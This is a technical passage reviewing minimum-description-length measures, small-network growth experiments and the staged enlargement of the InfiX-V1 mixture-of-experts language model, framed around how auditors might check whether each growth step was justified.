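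Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use singular learning theory to extend description length to such models. They base the cost of a model on the share of all parameter settings that would do about equally well. If a quarter of the settings would do, it takes two bits to point to that region, and if only one in a thousand would do, it takes about ten. More data make finer differences between models worth describing, so the acceptable error ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The share of acceptable settings then shrinks roughly as ε raised to the power λ, which makes the cost approximately

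λ log₂ n

plus smaller terms. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If there are d parameters and none are redundant, λ is d/2, which gives the standard count. Redundancy makes λ smaller.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss exceeds the minimum by w₁² + w₂². The acceptable settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1 and describing the model takes about 10 bits with 1,000 examples. If the excess loss is only w₁², the second parameter has no effect, and the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Then λ is ½ and the description takes about 5 bits. Similarly, if the 12-parameter neuron raised λ by 2 instead of 6, it would add 20 bits to the description length instead of 60.

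The proof applies to large numbers of independent examples from a source that the model can represent exactly. To see whether the idea is useful in practice, Urdshals and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by a set amount. Over much of training, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated learning coefficient (R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

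The estimated coefficient also rose during training, although the models stayed the same size. A network can therefore come to hold more information without any growth step. However, the estimates are not yet reliable enough to use for approving additions. They are sensitive to the estimation method's settings, and nobody knows the true values for large language models.

### Prequential codes

A prequential code avoids having to put a price on the weights because Alice never sends them:

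1. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree exactly how to train them, including any random choices.
2. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the untrained network's prediction.
3. Both train their networks on that label, so the two networks remain identical.
4. Alice sends the next label in a code based on the updated prediction, and they continue in this way to the end.

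The code length is the sum of the network's losses on each example, measured before it trains on that example. Bob ends up with all the labels and the trained network. To save computation, Alice can send the labels in blocks, so that she and Bob retrain the network only between blocks.

Blier and Ollivier used a prequential code to compress MNIST's labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their length without a model. Their network had eight layers and was 99.5% accurate on test images. They concluded that a model with many parameters can still compress data well. A network's size affects the length of a prequential code only if it changes how quickly the network learns. A neuron that never learns anything adds no bits, so a developer who wanted to keep it out would have to require any addition to shorten the code by a minimum amount.

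To test a growth step, a developer could copy the network, enlarge one copy and train both on the same new examples. Here is how the comparison might look for 1,000 examples, in blocks of 250:

| Examples | Average loss without the addition | Average loss with the addition | Running difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 1.00 bits | 1.10 bits | +25 bits |
| 251–500 | 0.98 bits | 0.98 bits | +25 bits |
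| 501–750 | 0.97 bits | 0.90 bits | +7.5 bits |
| 751–1,000 | 0.96 bits | 0.85 bits | −20 bits |

The enlarged network saves 20 bits overall, but a developer who stopped the trial after 750 examples would have rejected it. Blier and Ollivier observed a similar delay, called the catch-up phenomenon. On CIFAR-10, one large network needed 1,000 examples before it used fewer bits per new label than encoding without a model, and 5,000 before it used fewer bits in total. They reduced the problem by switching between models as the data came in. A growing network could have a similar advantage, since it is small when there is little data.

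### Excess description length

Part of a prequential code describes randomness that no model could predict, and the rest reflects what the network has learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i when the network first processes it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished network's average loss on fresh examples.

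Suppose a network has losses of 2.0, 1.6, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5 bits on five examples, and a final test loss of 0.4. The prequential code length is the sum of the first five losses, 6.0 bits. Encoding five fresh examples with the finished network would take 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 bits, so the excess description length is 4.0 bits. This excess measures how much generally useful information the network has absorbed from the labels. If the labels were coin flips, each would take one bit both during training and afterwards, and the excess would be zero. The excess can be negative if the network overfits and becomes worse at predicting fresh examples.

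Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study a different question, how much structure a learner with limited computing can extract from data. Their simplest estimate, the area under the loss curve above the final loss, is nevertheless almost the same. They stress that it measures how much structure a model has absorbed, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. They also found that some orderings of the same data gave a worse training loss but more structure and better results on new tasks. A developer who approved additions only by their effect on training loss could miss such gains.

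A growth record could include the excess description length for the period between two growth steps, calculated from losses that developers already log and one test at the end. The number would cover the whole network, and Donoway and colleagues leave open whether the bits can be divided among layers. They warn that a network often begins by learning the format of the answers, which can look like rapid progress, and they recommend counting only the loss on the answers themselves.

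Their main purpose is to distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a model something new, which should take many bits, from elicitation, which should take few. Suppose a model can answer questions in either English or French but has no information about which the user wants. One bit is enough to specify the language, and it might change every later answer. A large change in behaviour can therefore add very little to a record of bits.

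One of their idealised cases is more encouraging for auditors. If a skill has ten components and each random example teaches one of them, covering all ten takes about 29 examples on average. The number of bits the network absorbs per example peaks when almost all the components have been covered. In a real network, such a peak might be a useful signal to run tests, though auditors could not tell from it which skill was involved.

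### Predicting when a feature appears

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence here that bit counts can predict what a network learns. The paper starts from the two-part code. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves a loss of 0.8 bits per example, while a complex rule takes 600 bits and leaves 0.3. With 500 examples, the simple rule has the shorter total, 500 bits against 750. The totals are equal at 1,000 examples, and beyond that the complex rule has the shorter total. A network that behaves like a good compressor should switch rules at about that point.

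To test this, they altered MNIST images so that a network could judge whether a digit was above or below 5 from its shape, its colour or a watermark at the edge of the image. They estimated the description length of each feature by training networks on data in which the other features were shuffled, and measuring the area under the loss curve above its final level. Then they trained new networks on datasets of increasing size and checked which features the networks relied on. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. When networks had to learn more patterns to use the watermark, they began to rely on it at larger dataset sizes, as predicted.

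This supports using bits to track learning, but it counts against the assumption that new abilities wait for a growth step. The networks learned new features because they had more data, without growing. The switches were also more gradual than the theory predicts. The researchers knew all three features in advance and could build data that isolated each one, which nobody can do for every skill a language model might learn. Marty and colleagues also suggest that earlier training reduces the number of bits needed to learn related features. If so, a developer could not rely on bit counts from one model to predict when the next would learn the same feature.

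### Naming the missing capability

Growth algorithms record where a network needs help but not what kind. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, offer a way to supply the missing name. They represent a capability as a function f that adds something to each input, and call it helpful if it shortens the code for the labels:

L(y | x, f) < L(y | x)

Here x stands for the inputs and y for the labels, and they estimate both lengths with prequential codes.

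Perez and colleagues first tried the method on questions about images, such as whether there are more cubes than spheres. Giving the network the number of each made the code shorter, as expected. They then turned to HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Other researchers had disagreed about whether splitting these questions into simpler ones helped. Marking the paragraphs that answered the simpler questions shortened the code, and did so more for a network trained from scratch than for one already trained on general text.

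A developer could use the same test before a growth step. If a calculator's results allowed a language model's training text to be encoded in far fewer bits, the developer could log the model's lack of arithmetic as the reason for growth. That would be far more informative than a gradient. It would still not prove that the model needed more capacity, because the existing network might learn arithmetic with further training. The developer would also have to think of testing arithmetic.

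On HotpotQA, the benefit grew as the network improved, then shrank once its loss was low. Perez and colleagues suggest that a network needs some understanding of a task before the help is useful, and later learns to do the task without it. The same capability could therefore appear important only in the middle of training.

### Dividing capacity between layers

Amaefuna, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation*, use the trade-off between cost and benefit to decide how many experts each layer should have. They score layer k by

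ζₖ² = gₖᵀ Hₖ⁻¹ gₖ

where gₖ is the gradient for the layer's weights and Hₖ is the curvature of the loss, adjusted so that it is always positive. Half of this score is the largest fall in loss that a quadratic approximation predicts from changing that layer alone. The formula closely resembles the natural expansion score of Self-Expanding Neural Networks.

Dividing each score by the total gives the layer's share, qₖ. In the simplest version of the method, the number of experts eₖ in each layer is chosen to minimise

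Σₖ [ α cₖ eₖ − γ qₖ ln(1 + eₖ) ]

within a fixed computing budget. The cost of an expert in layer k is cₖ, and α and γ set the weight given to costs and benefits. The logarithm means that each further expert in the same layer brings less benefit. Suppose three layers have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, experts cost the same everywhere and the budget allows seven. The best allocation is five, two and none. At that point the next small addition would be equally valuable in every layer, since 0.6/6, 0.3/3 and 0.1/1 are all 0.1.

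Amaefuna and colleagues say that these quantities are "MDL-inspired surrogates", not real code lengths. The score measures how much the loss could fall if the existing weights changed, so a high score may mean that a layer needs more training rather than more experts.

In experiments, they replaced the score with an easier one from an earlier method, LayerIF, and compared their way of turning it into numbers of experts with LayerIF's. On Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, their allocation averaged 83.07% accuracy over five tests, against 80.41% for LayerIF. A 13.4-point gain on one science test accounts for the whole difference. With a second version of the scores, the averages were 84.06% and 83.39%, and on Gemma-7B, a similar model, the two methods nearly tied (87.52% and 87.46%). When they used the same approach to decide which weights to remove, results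 were mixed. These experiments provide little evidence about whether bit counts identify the right additions, because neither the scores nor the costs were in bits.

### Choosing the threshold and the code

*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) gives a simple mathematical model of how a mind might acquire concepts. Experiences are points in space, and concepts are the directions available for describing them. The model adds a new direction only if it removes more squared error than a fixed penalty, λ (unrelated to the learning coefficient). Suppose the only concept is the horizontal direction, and the experiences are the points (3, 4) and (1, 2). The horizontal direction misses the vertical parts, 4 and 2, so adding a vertical direction would remove 4² + 2² = 20 units of squared error. The model would add it if λ is below 20.

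Under this model, an addition that doesn't reduce an existing error is never justified, because it increases the penalty with no benefit. But repetition can be enough to justify an addition. If λ is 10, a single experience with a squared error of 4 does not justify a new direction, but three identical copies do. Duplicated documents in a training set could similarly cause a growth rule to add capacity. The theory doesn't determine the penalty λ, so whoever sets it largely decides how much the system grows.

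Real codes have the same problem, though less obviously. Blier and Ollivier collected the following figures for MNIST. The networks differ from row to row, and the figures for stored weights leave out the bits needed to encode the labels, so the true totals would be higher.

| Code | Length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199,000 bits | 10% |
| Every weight stored with 32 bits | over 8,600,000 bits | 98.4% |
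| Weights stored in compressed form | over 400,000 bits | 98.4% |
| Variational code | 22,200 bits | 98.2% |
| Prequential code | 4,100 bits | 99.5% |

The variational code describes each weight as a range of likely values instead of an exact number. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses it alongside the prequential code because simple codes for parameters are highly inefficient in deep models. With a two-part or variational code, someone must decide in advance which weights count as likely and so get short descriptions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) addresses this choice, which it calls a "seemingly arbitrary prior", by proving that asymptotically optimal codes exist for a class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. This only partly solves the problem, because an asymptotic guarantee does not settle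 whether a particular layer saves more bits in describing the data than are needed to describe the layer itself.

Prequential codes require choosing a training method instead of a prior. For example, Donoway and colleagues note that a higher learning rate might give worse early predictions but a better final model, which would change the excess description length. Perez and colleagues reduce this dependence by training several types of network and using whichever gives the shortest code for each block. Alice must then tell Bob which type she used for each block after the first, which needs no trained model. With ten types and nine blocks, this adds only about 27 bits.

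For an audit, committing to a code in advance matters more than finding the perfect one. If developers could choose the code after seeing the results, they could pick one that describes a favoured addition in few bits. It would also no longer be valid to argue that large reductions in description length cannot be luck.

### Savings that appear only after training

A developer cannot know how many bits an addition will save until they have trained the enlarged network. Training copies with and without the addition gives a fair comparison but roughly doubles the computing needed for the trial. A shorter trial uses less computing, but the catch-up phenomenon makes the developer more likely to reject useful additions.

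The alternative is to predict the saving. When the loss is in nats, Amaefuna and colleagues convert it to bits at about 1.44 bits per nat. A predicted fall of 0.001 nats per example, over a million examples, would save about 1,440 bits, far more than the 120 bits needed to describe a 12-parameter neuron. But such a prediction, like the scores that growth algorithms use, covers only small changes from the current weights. An auditor deciding immediately after a growth step whether to run tests would have the prediction but not the measured saving.

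### Rare skills

The most important objection for safety is that a rare skill may have almost no effect on the average loss. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs lowers the expected loss by only about π × Δ bits per example.

Suppose a dangerous skill saves 2 bits on each relevant token, and one token in ten million is relevant. The average saving is 0.0000002 bits per token, a hundred-thousandth of what would justify adding a billion parameters. Over a trillion tokens the skill would save 200,000 bits, which by the standard count could justify about 10,000 parameters. A rule that added single neurons might therefore add capacity for it. But a developer who adds whole layers would justify each one by its effect on common text, and the skill could develop in a new layer without changing that justification. The usual checks would probably miss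 it too, since a validation set of ten million tokens would contain about one relevant token.

Counting bits separately for each type of text, as a developer could do with TINY's shortfall, would make the saving easy to see. The same skill saves 2,000 bits on 1,000 relevant tokens. But auditors would need to choose the topics, such as virology or software exploits, and collect the text beforehand, so the counts would not show a skill nobody had thought to look for.

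## Controlled experiments with small networks that grow

Small networks train quickly enough for researchers to repeat each run with several seeds, which set the random starting weights. As a check, researchers can keep a grown network's final architecture, discard its weights and retrain it from scratch. Any difference in accuracy must then come from the growing process, because the two networks are the same size.

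### Growing compared with training at full size

The image classifiers in *ROOTS* grew in 100 steps, one per pass through the training data, and then trained for another 100 passes at their final size. Every addition preserved the network's function, and each step used an equal share of a computing budget. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) also grew networks on a schedule, in five cycles of 40 passes each. It used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

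| Experiment | Accuracy when grown | Same architecture trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| *ROOTS*, VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| *ROOTS*, ResNet-18 network on Tiny-ImageNet | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| Lillo and Cheney, convolutional network | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Lillo and Cheney, residual network, growth near the output only | 61.2% | 61.7% |
| Lillo and Cheney, residual network, growth throughout | 58.5% | 59.2% |

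In four of the five rows, the difference is less than a point. In *ROOTS*, the grown network was slightly behind on CIFAR-10 but slightly ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

The exception is the convolutional network, where growing added four points. When Lillo and Cheney trained this network from scratch, it got worse with size, from 52.1% with a fifth of the weights in its growing layers to 50.3% with half and 49.7% with all of them. Grown networks improved with size, from 52.3% with a fifth to 54.3% with half. Whether a network needs more neurons can therefore depend on its training so far as well as the task.

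In *Growing Neural Networks*, Radhakrishnan, Lindner and colleagues (2025) found an even larger benefit on toy problems. They treated the number of neurons as one more quantity for training to adjust. In 200 trials of fitting a simple curve with five neurons, the average final loss of fixed networks was about five times that of grown ones. On a spiral classification task, grown networks were as accurate as fixed networks with twice as many neurons. But networks that grew quickly did no better than fixed ones, and those that grew too slowly did worse because they were still small when training ended. Networks did best when they reached full size near the end of training.

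These results don't show that the additions were necessary. In all three cases, the experimenters chose the final size or the computing budget in advance, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues included the target size in the loss function. Starting small can help even if no mechanism detects a shortage of capacity.

### Choosing where to grow

The rule in *ROOTS* determines only where to add channels, on the assumption that a new channel will eventually be as useful as the average existing one in the same block. To test whether location matters, the experimenters also placed channels at random under the same computing budget.

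| Method on Tiny-ImageNet | Accuracy when grown | Final architecture trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | – | 66.2% |
| Random placement | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' gradient rule | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| Neuron splitting with a computing budget | 62.6% | 59.0% |
| *ROOTS* | 67.4% | 67.1% |

Placing new parts at random worked better than two rules that measure where a network needs more capacity. The developers of a competing method ran these tests, and they may have tuned their own rule more carefully. Even so, the result shows that a plausible measurement doesn't guarantee a good location. An auditor should ask for a comparison with random placement before treating the recorded location as informative.

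A simpler version of the rule, which ignores the curvature of the loss, reached almost the same accuracy (67.5%), but it needed more parameters and, on CIFAR-100, distributed channels much less evenly. Logs from two similarly accurate networks could therefore record growth in different layers. In a grid search over widths for a smaller network on CIFAR-100, the best combination within the budget reached 70.6% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for the standard one. The similar performance of such different layouts suggests that the task does not strongly determine where capacity has to go.

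### Easy data, hard data and different seeds

If need triggers growth, networks should grow more on harder problems and stop when they are large enough. *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth* is the largest test of this, with 34,596 training runs on 12 datasets of brain-wave recordings (EEG). The networks learned to classify which movement a person was imagining. They grew using a version of TINY, the method that looks for changes a layer cannot express. Every five passes, the algorithm could accept or reject a proposed addition. The experimenters compared each grown network with a standard fixed-size network.

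| Network | Opportunities that ended in rejection | Average score compared with the fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowFBCSPNet | 74.9% | +2.9 points |
| SCCNet | 3.5% | +0.4 points |
| Deep network | 0.7% | −4.0 points |

These scores come from training and testing within one recording session. ShallowFBCSPNet could grow from 8 filters to 40 but typically had 26 at its best checkpoint. It beat its fixed counterpart while using 57% as many parameters. The result for SCCNet is too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison for the deep network is unfair because the software could not grow the standard design, so the experimenters had to substitute a different one.

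The rejection rates differ enormously, even though all three networks worked on the same 12 datasets. *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth* attributes this to an earlier step, in which the algorithm gives each candidate neuron a strength and keeps those with at least 10% of the highest strength. In ShallowFBCSPNet, the strengths varied by a factor of a thousand or more, so most candidates fell below the threshold. In the deep network, they were so similar that nearly all passed. Because the threshold is relative, it keeps some candidates even when all of them are weak. For example, it keeps two of three candidates whether their strengths are 100, 50 and 5 or 1, 0.5 and 0.05. The experimenters had tried a fixed threshold, but for a given network it accepted either every candidate or none.

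Final size did follow the amount of data. No ShallowFBCSPNet reached 40 filters on a dataset with 16 training examples per run, while 94% did on one with 230 examples. Across the 12 datasets, the correlation between final size and amount of data was 0.77. This roughly fits a description-length criterion, under which more examples justify more parameters. The correlation is weaker evidence that size follows task difficulty, because the datasets also differ in their subjects and number of classes.

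de Lambilly and Duffner (2026), in *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning*, use a trigger that sounds closer to need. Each weight has a gate that training can close, and every open gate adds a small penalty to the loss. The network grows when it has almost stopped closing gates, which the algorithm defines as having less than 5% fewer open gates than the average over the last ten passes. With an average of 200,000, for example, a network with 192,000 open gates would grow. The growth step adds neurons to every layer and a new layer to every block, and training then closes the gates of weights that do not earn their place.

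They compared this method with pruning alone, starting from networks of the same size and averaging over ten runs:

| Data | Pruning alone | Growth and pruning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.8%, 5,800 weights | 99.4%, 6,200 weights |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 91.6%, 697,000 weights | 92.2%, 158,000 weights |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 64.1%, 411,000 weights | 66.6%, 180,000 weights |

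The final networks were larger for harder data, but much of that was due to choices de Lambilly and Duffner made. They gave the photograph tasks far larger starting networks and set the number of growth steps at 12 for every dataset. Comparing the two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, is fairer because their networks started with the same hidden layers. The CIFAR-100 networks ended up 14% larger, but sizes varied about as much between runs (12% for CIFAR-10 and 16% for CIFAR-100). CIFAR-100 also requires ten times as many outputs, so the size difference is little evidence that the method measures difficulty.

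De Lambilly and Duffner closely examined one CIFAR-10 run in which the network had more than 700,000 weights with almost permanently open gates before its first growth step. By the end, it was more accurate but had only slightly more than 200,000 weights in use. The network may have had too few layers when it first grew, but it almost certainly had enough weights. De Lambilly and Duffner suggest that the additions helped training find better solutions, which the network could then express with fewer weights. A log entry listing "insufficient capacity" as the reason for the first addition would therefore have been misleading.

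### How soon new neurons become useful

A growth record is supposed to include the measured effect of each addition, but the immediate effect may be too small to measure. In *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth*, the predicted benefit of a typical growth step was about one four-thousandth of the gain from one ordinary pass through the data for ShallowFBCSPNet, and about a tenth for the deep network. From one pass before a growth step to one pass after it, the average change in loss on held-out data was about zero for all three networks, and any benefit came from the training that followed.

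Lillo and Cheney measured how often each neuron was active during that training and how large a gradient it received. In the convolutional network, new neurons were about as active as older ones almost immediately, but their gradients were much smaller and stayed so throughout the 40 passes before the next growth step. A network can therefore use a new neuron's signal well before training has shaped that neuron for the task.

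The activity is partly a product of the selection rule, which picks neurons that would often be active. The weak gradients persisted when Lillo and Cheney selected neurons by gradient instead, so the rule doesn't explain them. When they used 10 or 20 growth steps instead of 5 in the same 200 passes, accuracy over the course of training was lower. The drop was largest in residual networks that grew in most of their layers. An auditor would want small, frequent additions because they would make a more detailed record, but they would also leave each addition less time to become useful.

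A large gradient is not a reliable sign that a new neuron has become useful. Lillo and Cheney tried several ways to help new neurons, such as temporarily raising their learning rate or copying training statistics from an older neuron. Across these variants, larger early gradients went with lower final accuracy (a correlation of −0.62). Changing the neurons' response curve strengthened their gradients but reduced the residual network's accuracy from about 58% to 54%. The same change helped the network learn a new task faster, in which the images stayed the same but the labels were shuffled between classes. An auditor who tested only current accuracy would miss this difference in how quickly a model can learn something new.

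de Lambilly and Duffner encountered a more basic problem with function-preserving additions. They first gave new neurons output weights of zero. Training then discarded every new neuron, because its gates added to the penalty before it had learned anything useful. Random output weights solved the problem, but at the cost of a sudden disturbance at each growth step. *ROOTS* used zero output weights successfully, without a penalty on size. Any rule that charges for new capacity straight away risks the same outcome, so a developer who wants both a size penalty and clean before-and-after tests may need to delay the penalty.

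### Networks selected by description length

The clearest evidence that a network can acquire the parts a task requires comes from a much slower method. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) searched for the network with the shortest two-part code, which is the total number of bits needed to encode the network and its training data. These networks are recurrent, so they read a sequence one symbol at a time and can carry forward information from earlier symbols.

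The code describes every neuron and connection, and writes each weight as a fraction. A weight of 0.6, or 3/5, takes 13 bits, while 0.61, or 61/100, takes 29. A small change in a weight can therefore cause a large jump in description length. Ordinary training needs a loss that changes smoothly, so Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeats these steps:

1. Pick two networks at random from a population and compare their total description lengths.
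2. Copy the one with the shorter total and make one random change to the copy, such as adding or removing a neuron or connection, or altering a weight.
3. Replace the one with the longer total with the altered copy.

The networks began with no neurons between input and output. For each task, 125,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations, and the researchers repeated the search with three seeds. A neuron could arise by chance at any time, but it was likely to survive only if it saved more bits than were needed to describe it.

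One task was to predict the next symbol in strings such as aaabbb, which have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The winning network used a single added neuron as a counter that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b, so its values for aaabbb are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. When the counter reaches zero, the network predicts the end of the string. The network learned from 500 strings with at most 22 a's, and made no mistakes on the predictable symbols in strings with up to about a thousand a's. The best of 84 conventional setups got 99.8% of those symbols right.

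Lan and colleagues also proved that the network works for strings of any length. The counter is k after the kth a, and n − k after the kth b in a string with n of each. The researchers listed the value of every neuron at the start, during the a's, during the b's and after the last b. These four cases cover every valid string, and in all of them the predicted probabilities are within a millionth of the correct ones.

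Such a proof was possible because the network had very few neurons, its weights were simple fractions, and the task had an exact rule to compare the network with. The search had also removed most parts that did nothing. For strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, the network developed two counters. For strings in which the number of c's equals the number of a's and b's combined, it needed only one, although a person might expect two. So researchers who want to test a growth rule on tasks of known size may overestimate the size required.

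The search failed when the task required a more elaborate mechanism. To check that brackets and parentheses match, a network needs a stack, a memory that tracks which symbols are still open. Lan and colleagues built a suitable network of 23 neurons by hand. With 20,000 training strings, its total description length was 147,804 bits, shorter than the 148,497 bits of the best network the search found. They suggest that a partly built stack may be useless, in which case the intermediate steps would not shorten the description. A growth rule under which every addition must bring a benefit could fail for the same reason.

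### Description length compared with standard penalties

Most developers discourage overfitting with simpler penalties. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar genetic algorithm to compare both with description length. Each search included a network that already solved the task perfectly, to test whether optimizing the objective would preserve it.

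Each cell below gives the bits needed to describe the selected network, then how far its test loss was above the best possible value. When there was no penalty, the experimenters capped the network's description length at three times the starting network's.

| Objective | Equal a's and b's | Matching brackets, one type | Matching brackets, two types | Toy English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 139 bits, 0% | 113 bits, 0% | 579 bits, 0% | 870 bits, 0% |
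| Description length | 139 bits, 0.1% | 113 bits, 0.1% | 327 bits, 2.0% | 414 bits, 2.0% |
| L1 penalty | 460 bits, 0.2% | 753 bits, 7.5% | 1,629 bits, 16.1% | 1,215 bits, 12.6% |
| L2 penalty | 600 bits, 11.4% | 1,140 bits, 10.7% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |
| No penalty | 430 bits, 13.0% | 353 bits, 15.1% | 1,757 bits, 12.5% | 2,625 bits, 39.4% |

This is close to a test of whether a rule avoids enlarging a network that is already large enough. When the objective was description length, the selected networks stayed the same size or shrank. With the other objectives, they grew several times more complex in most cases, and fitted chance patterns in the training data. L1 and L2 penalties do not prevent this, because a tiny weight can still hold a lot of information in its decimal places.

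The two-bracket result also shows a weakness of description length as a test of whether a network needs more parts. The selected network took 252 fewer bits to describe than the perfect one but about 9 more bits to encode the training data, which had only 500 strings, so its total was 243 bits shorter. If the perfect network kept saving 9 bits per 500 strings, it would need about 14,000 strings to make up for its longer description, which fits with the advantage that Lan and colleagues' hand-built network had at 20,000. Someone who grew the smaller network on 500 strings would have had no grounds, by this measure, for adding the missing parts, even though the task's exact rule required them.

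The comparison used one seed, and because it started with perfect solutions, it tests the objective more than the search. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks take at most a few thousand bits to describe. The paper names the lack of a smooth objective as the main limitation and suggests approximations that ordinary training could use.

### Limits on what carries over to large models

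These experiments can refute general claims, such as that using a measurement to choose where to grow a network always works better than choosing at random. They are much less useful for predicting what a large language model would do, because each network learned one kind of task and the researchers mostly judged it by a single score. The experiments could show whether growth improved image recognition, but not whether an addition would give a model one new capability among thousands.

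The results also varied between designs of similar size. Growing helped a convolutional network but slightly harmed a residual one in the same study, and rejection rates ranged from 0.7% to 74.9% on the same data. Lillo and Cheney leave larger residual networks and attention-based networks, the family that includes most language models, to future work. It is also unclear how much time new neurons would need in a language model. Many of the small networks went through the same examples 200 times or more, whereas a language model may process much of its training text only once or a few times.

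Repeating the experiments would also be harder with a very large model. In the brain-wave experiments, scores for the same setup typically varied by 4.4 points between seeds, more than the largest average benefit from growing. The experimenters could see that benefit only by averaging over 324 people. A developer who trains one very large model has no such average, and could easily mistake a chance difference between two runs for the effect of growth.

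Proofs of correctness are even further from being applicable to language models. The search failed to find a 23-neuron stack, and a language model has billions of parameters. Even if an auditor could read the model perfectly, there would be no exact rule for writing a good essay or planning a chemical synthesis to check it against.

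## Large language models that were grown during training

By late 2026, developers had used growth on language models thousands of times larger than the networks in these small experiments. The main example is InfiX-V1, a model with 209 billion parameters that InfiX AI enlarged four times during training. As in most earlier work on growth, the aim was to save computation.

### How developers enlarge a transformer

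Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward part consists of experts and a router that picks which experts process each token. Developers can add layers, add experts, or make the router pick more experts per token. The last option adds no parameters, but each token passes through more of the network.

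New layers usually begin as copies of trained ones. In a model with layers 1-2-3-4, stacking puts a second copy of the model on top of the first, giving 1-2-3-4-1-2-3-4. Some developers drop layers where the copies meet; dropping one from each copy gives 1-2-3-2-3-4. Interposition puts each copied layer next to its original, giving 1-1-2-2-3-3-4-4.

By 2019, researchers were stacking layers to speed up the training of BERT, an early language model. SOLAR (2023) used stacking to enlarge a finished model from 7 billion parameters to 10.7 billion. LLaMA Pro (2024) inserted copied layers whose output weights were zero, so the model's outputs stayed the same, and then trained only those layers. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2025) instead makes each new layer by averaging its two neighbours, after matching up neurons with similar weights. It added 16 layers to a 32-layer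 model in one step, enlarging it from 8 billion parameters to 11.5 billion. The three later methods start from a model whose original training is over, so they provide little evidence about when a model in training runs short of capacity.

New experts are usually copies too. Exact copies would receive the same training signal and stay identical, so developers add a little random noise to the weights. *SPARKLING* (2026), a method for widening networks during training, keeps signals at their usual size and also makes the copies differ. Each measure improves the results, and using both works best.

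InfiX AI copies the busiest experts. Its router has a bias for each expert, and training lowers that bias when the expert receives too many tokens, so the busiest experts have the lowest biases. An auditor could learn more from which experts were copied than from a loss score, if the developer also recorded what kinds of text those experts were handling.

### The four growth steps of InfiX-V1

InfiX-V1 trained on 13.36 trillion tokens before its developers extended it to longer texts. It ended with 42 layers, and all but the first have 288 experts, of which the router picks 13 per token. About 14 billion of the 209 billion parameters are active for any one token. *InfiX-V1* (2026), the model's technical report, describes four growth steps:

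1. The router picks more experts per token. The loss is slightly higher for a few training steps, then drops below that of the model without growth.
2. Stacking adds layers. The loss jumps, but it falls clearly below its earlier level within 100 training steps.
3. Noisy copies of busy experts join the existing ones. The loss jumps again and takes much longer to recover.
4. The router picks more experts again, with the same mild effect as the first time.

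The developers say they trained the model at each size "until its gains begin to slow" and then enlarged it. They give no numerical threshold for the slowdown and no measurement that led to any particular enlargement. The timing may well have depended on how training was going, but an outsider could not check whether a given enlargement was due. The developers also planned for growth from the start, making the first version shallow and wide because they expected a deeper one to be harder to train after stacking.

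### What the growth law implies

The case for growth rests on smaller experiments. InfiX AI trained two mixture-of-experts models from scratch, with 1.4 billion and 3 billion parameters. It also reached each of those sizes by starting with two thirds of the layers and adding the rest partway through. Fitting a curve to the results gave two laws for the loss L:

From scratch: L = 2.426 × C^−0.0597

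Grown: L = 2.394 × C^−0.0597

C is the total training compute, including any spent before the growth step. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is what a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second does in a day. To find the saving, set the two losses equal and solve for the ratio of compute:

C(grown) / C(scratch) = (2.394 / 2.426)^(1/0.0597) = 0.9868^16.75 ≈ 0.80

The grown model therefore needs about 20% less compute to reach the same loss. For example, a model trained from scratch reaches a loss of 2.272 with 3 petaflop/s-days of compute, and a grown model reaches it with 2.4 petaflop/s-days. At equal compute the losses differ by only 1.3%, but loss falls so slowly as compute increases that this difference corresponds to a fifth of the compute.

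The saving may differ for a much larger model. Both laws share one exponent, so the fit assumes that growth saves the same percentage at every scale. The data come from two pairs of models, each with a single addition of layers. By the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the largest of these experiments took about 3 petaflop/s-days of training compute, and InfiX-V1 took up to 13,000. InfiX AI did not train a second InfiX-V1 from scratch for comparison.

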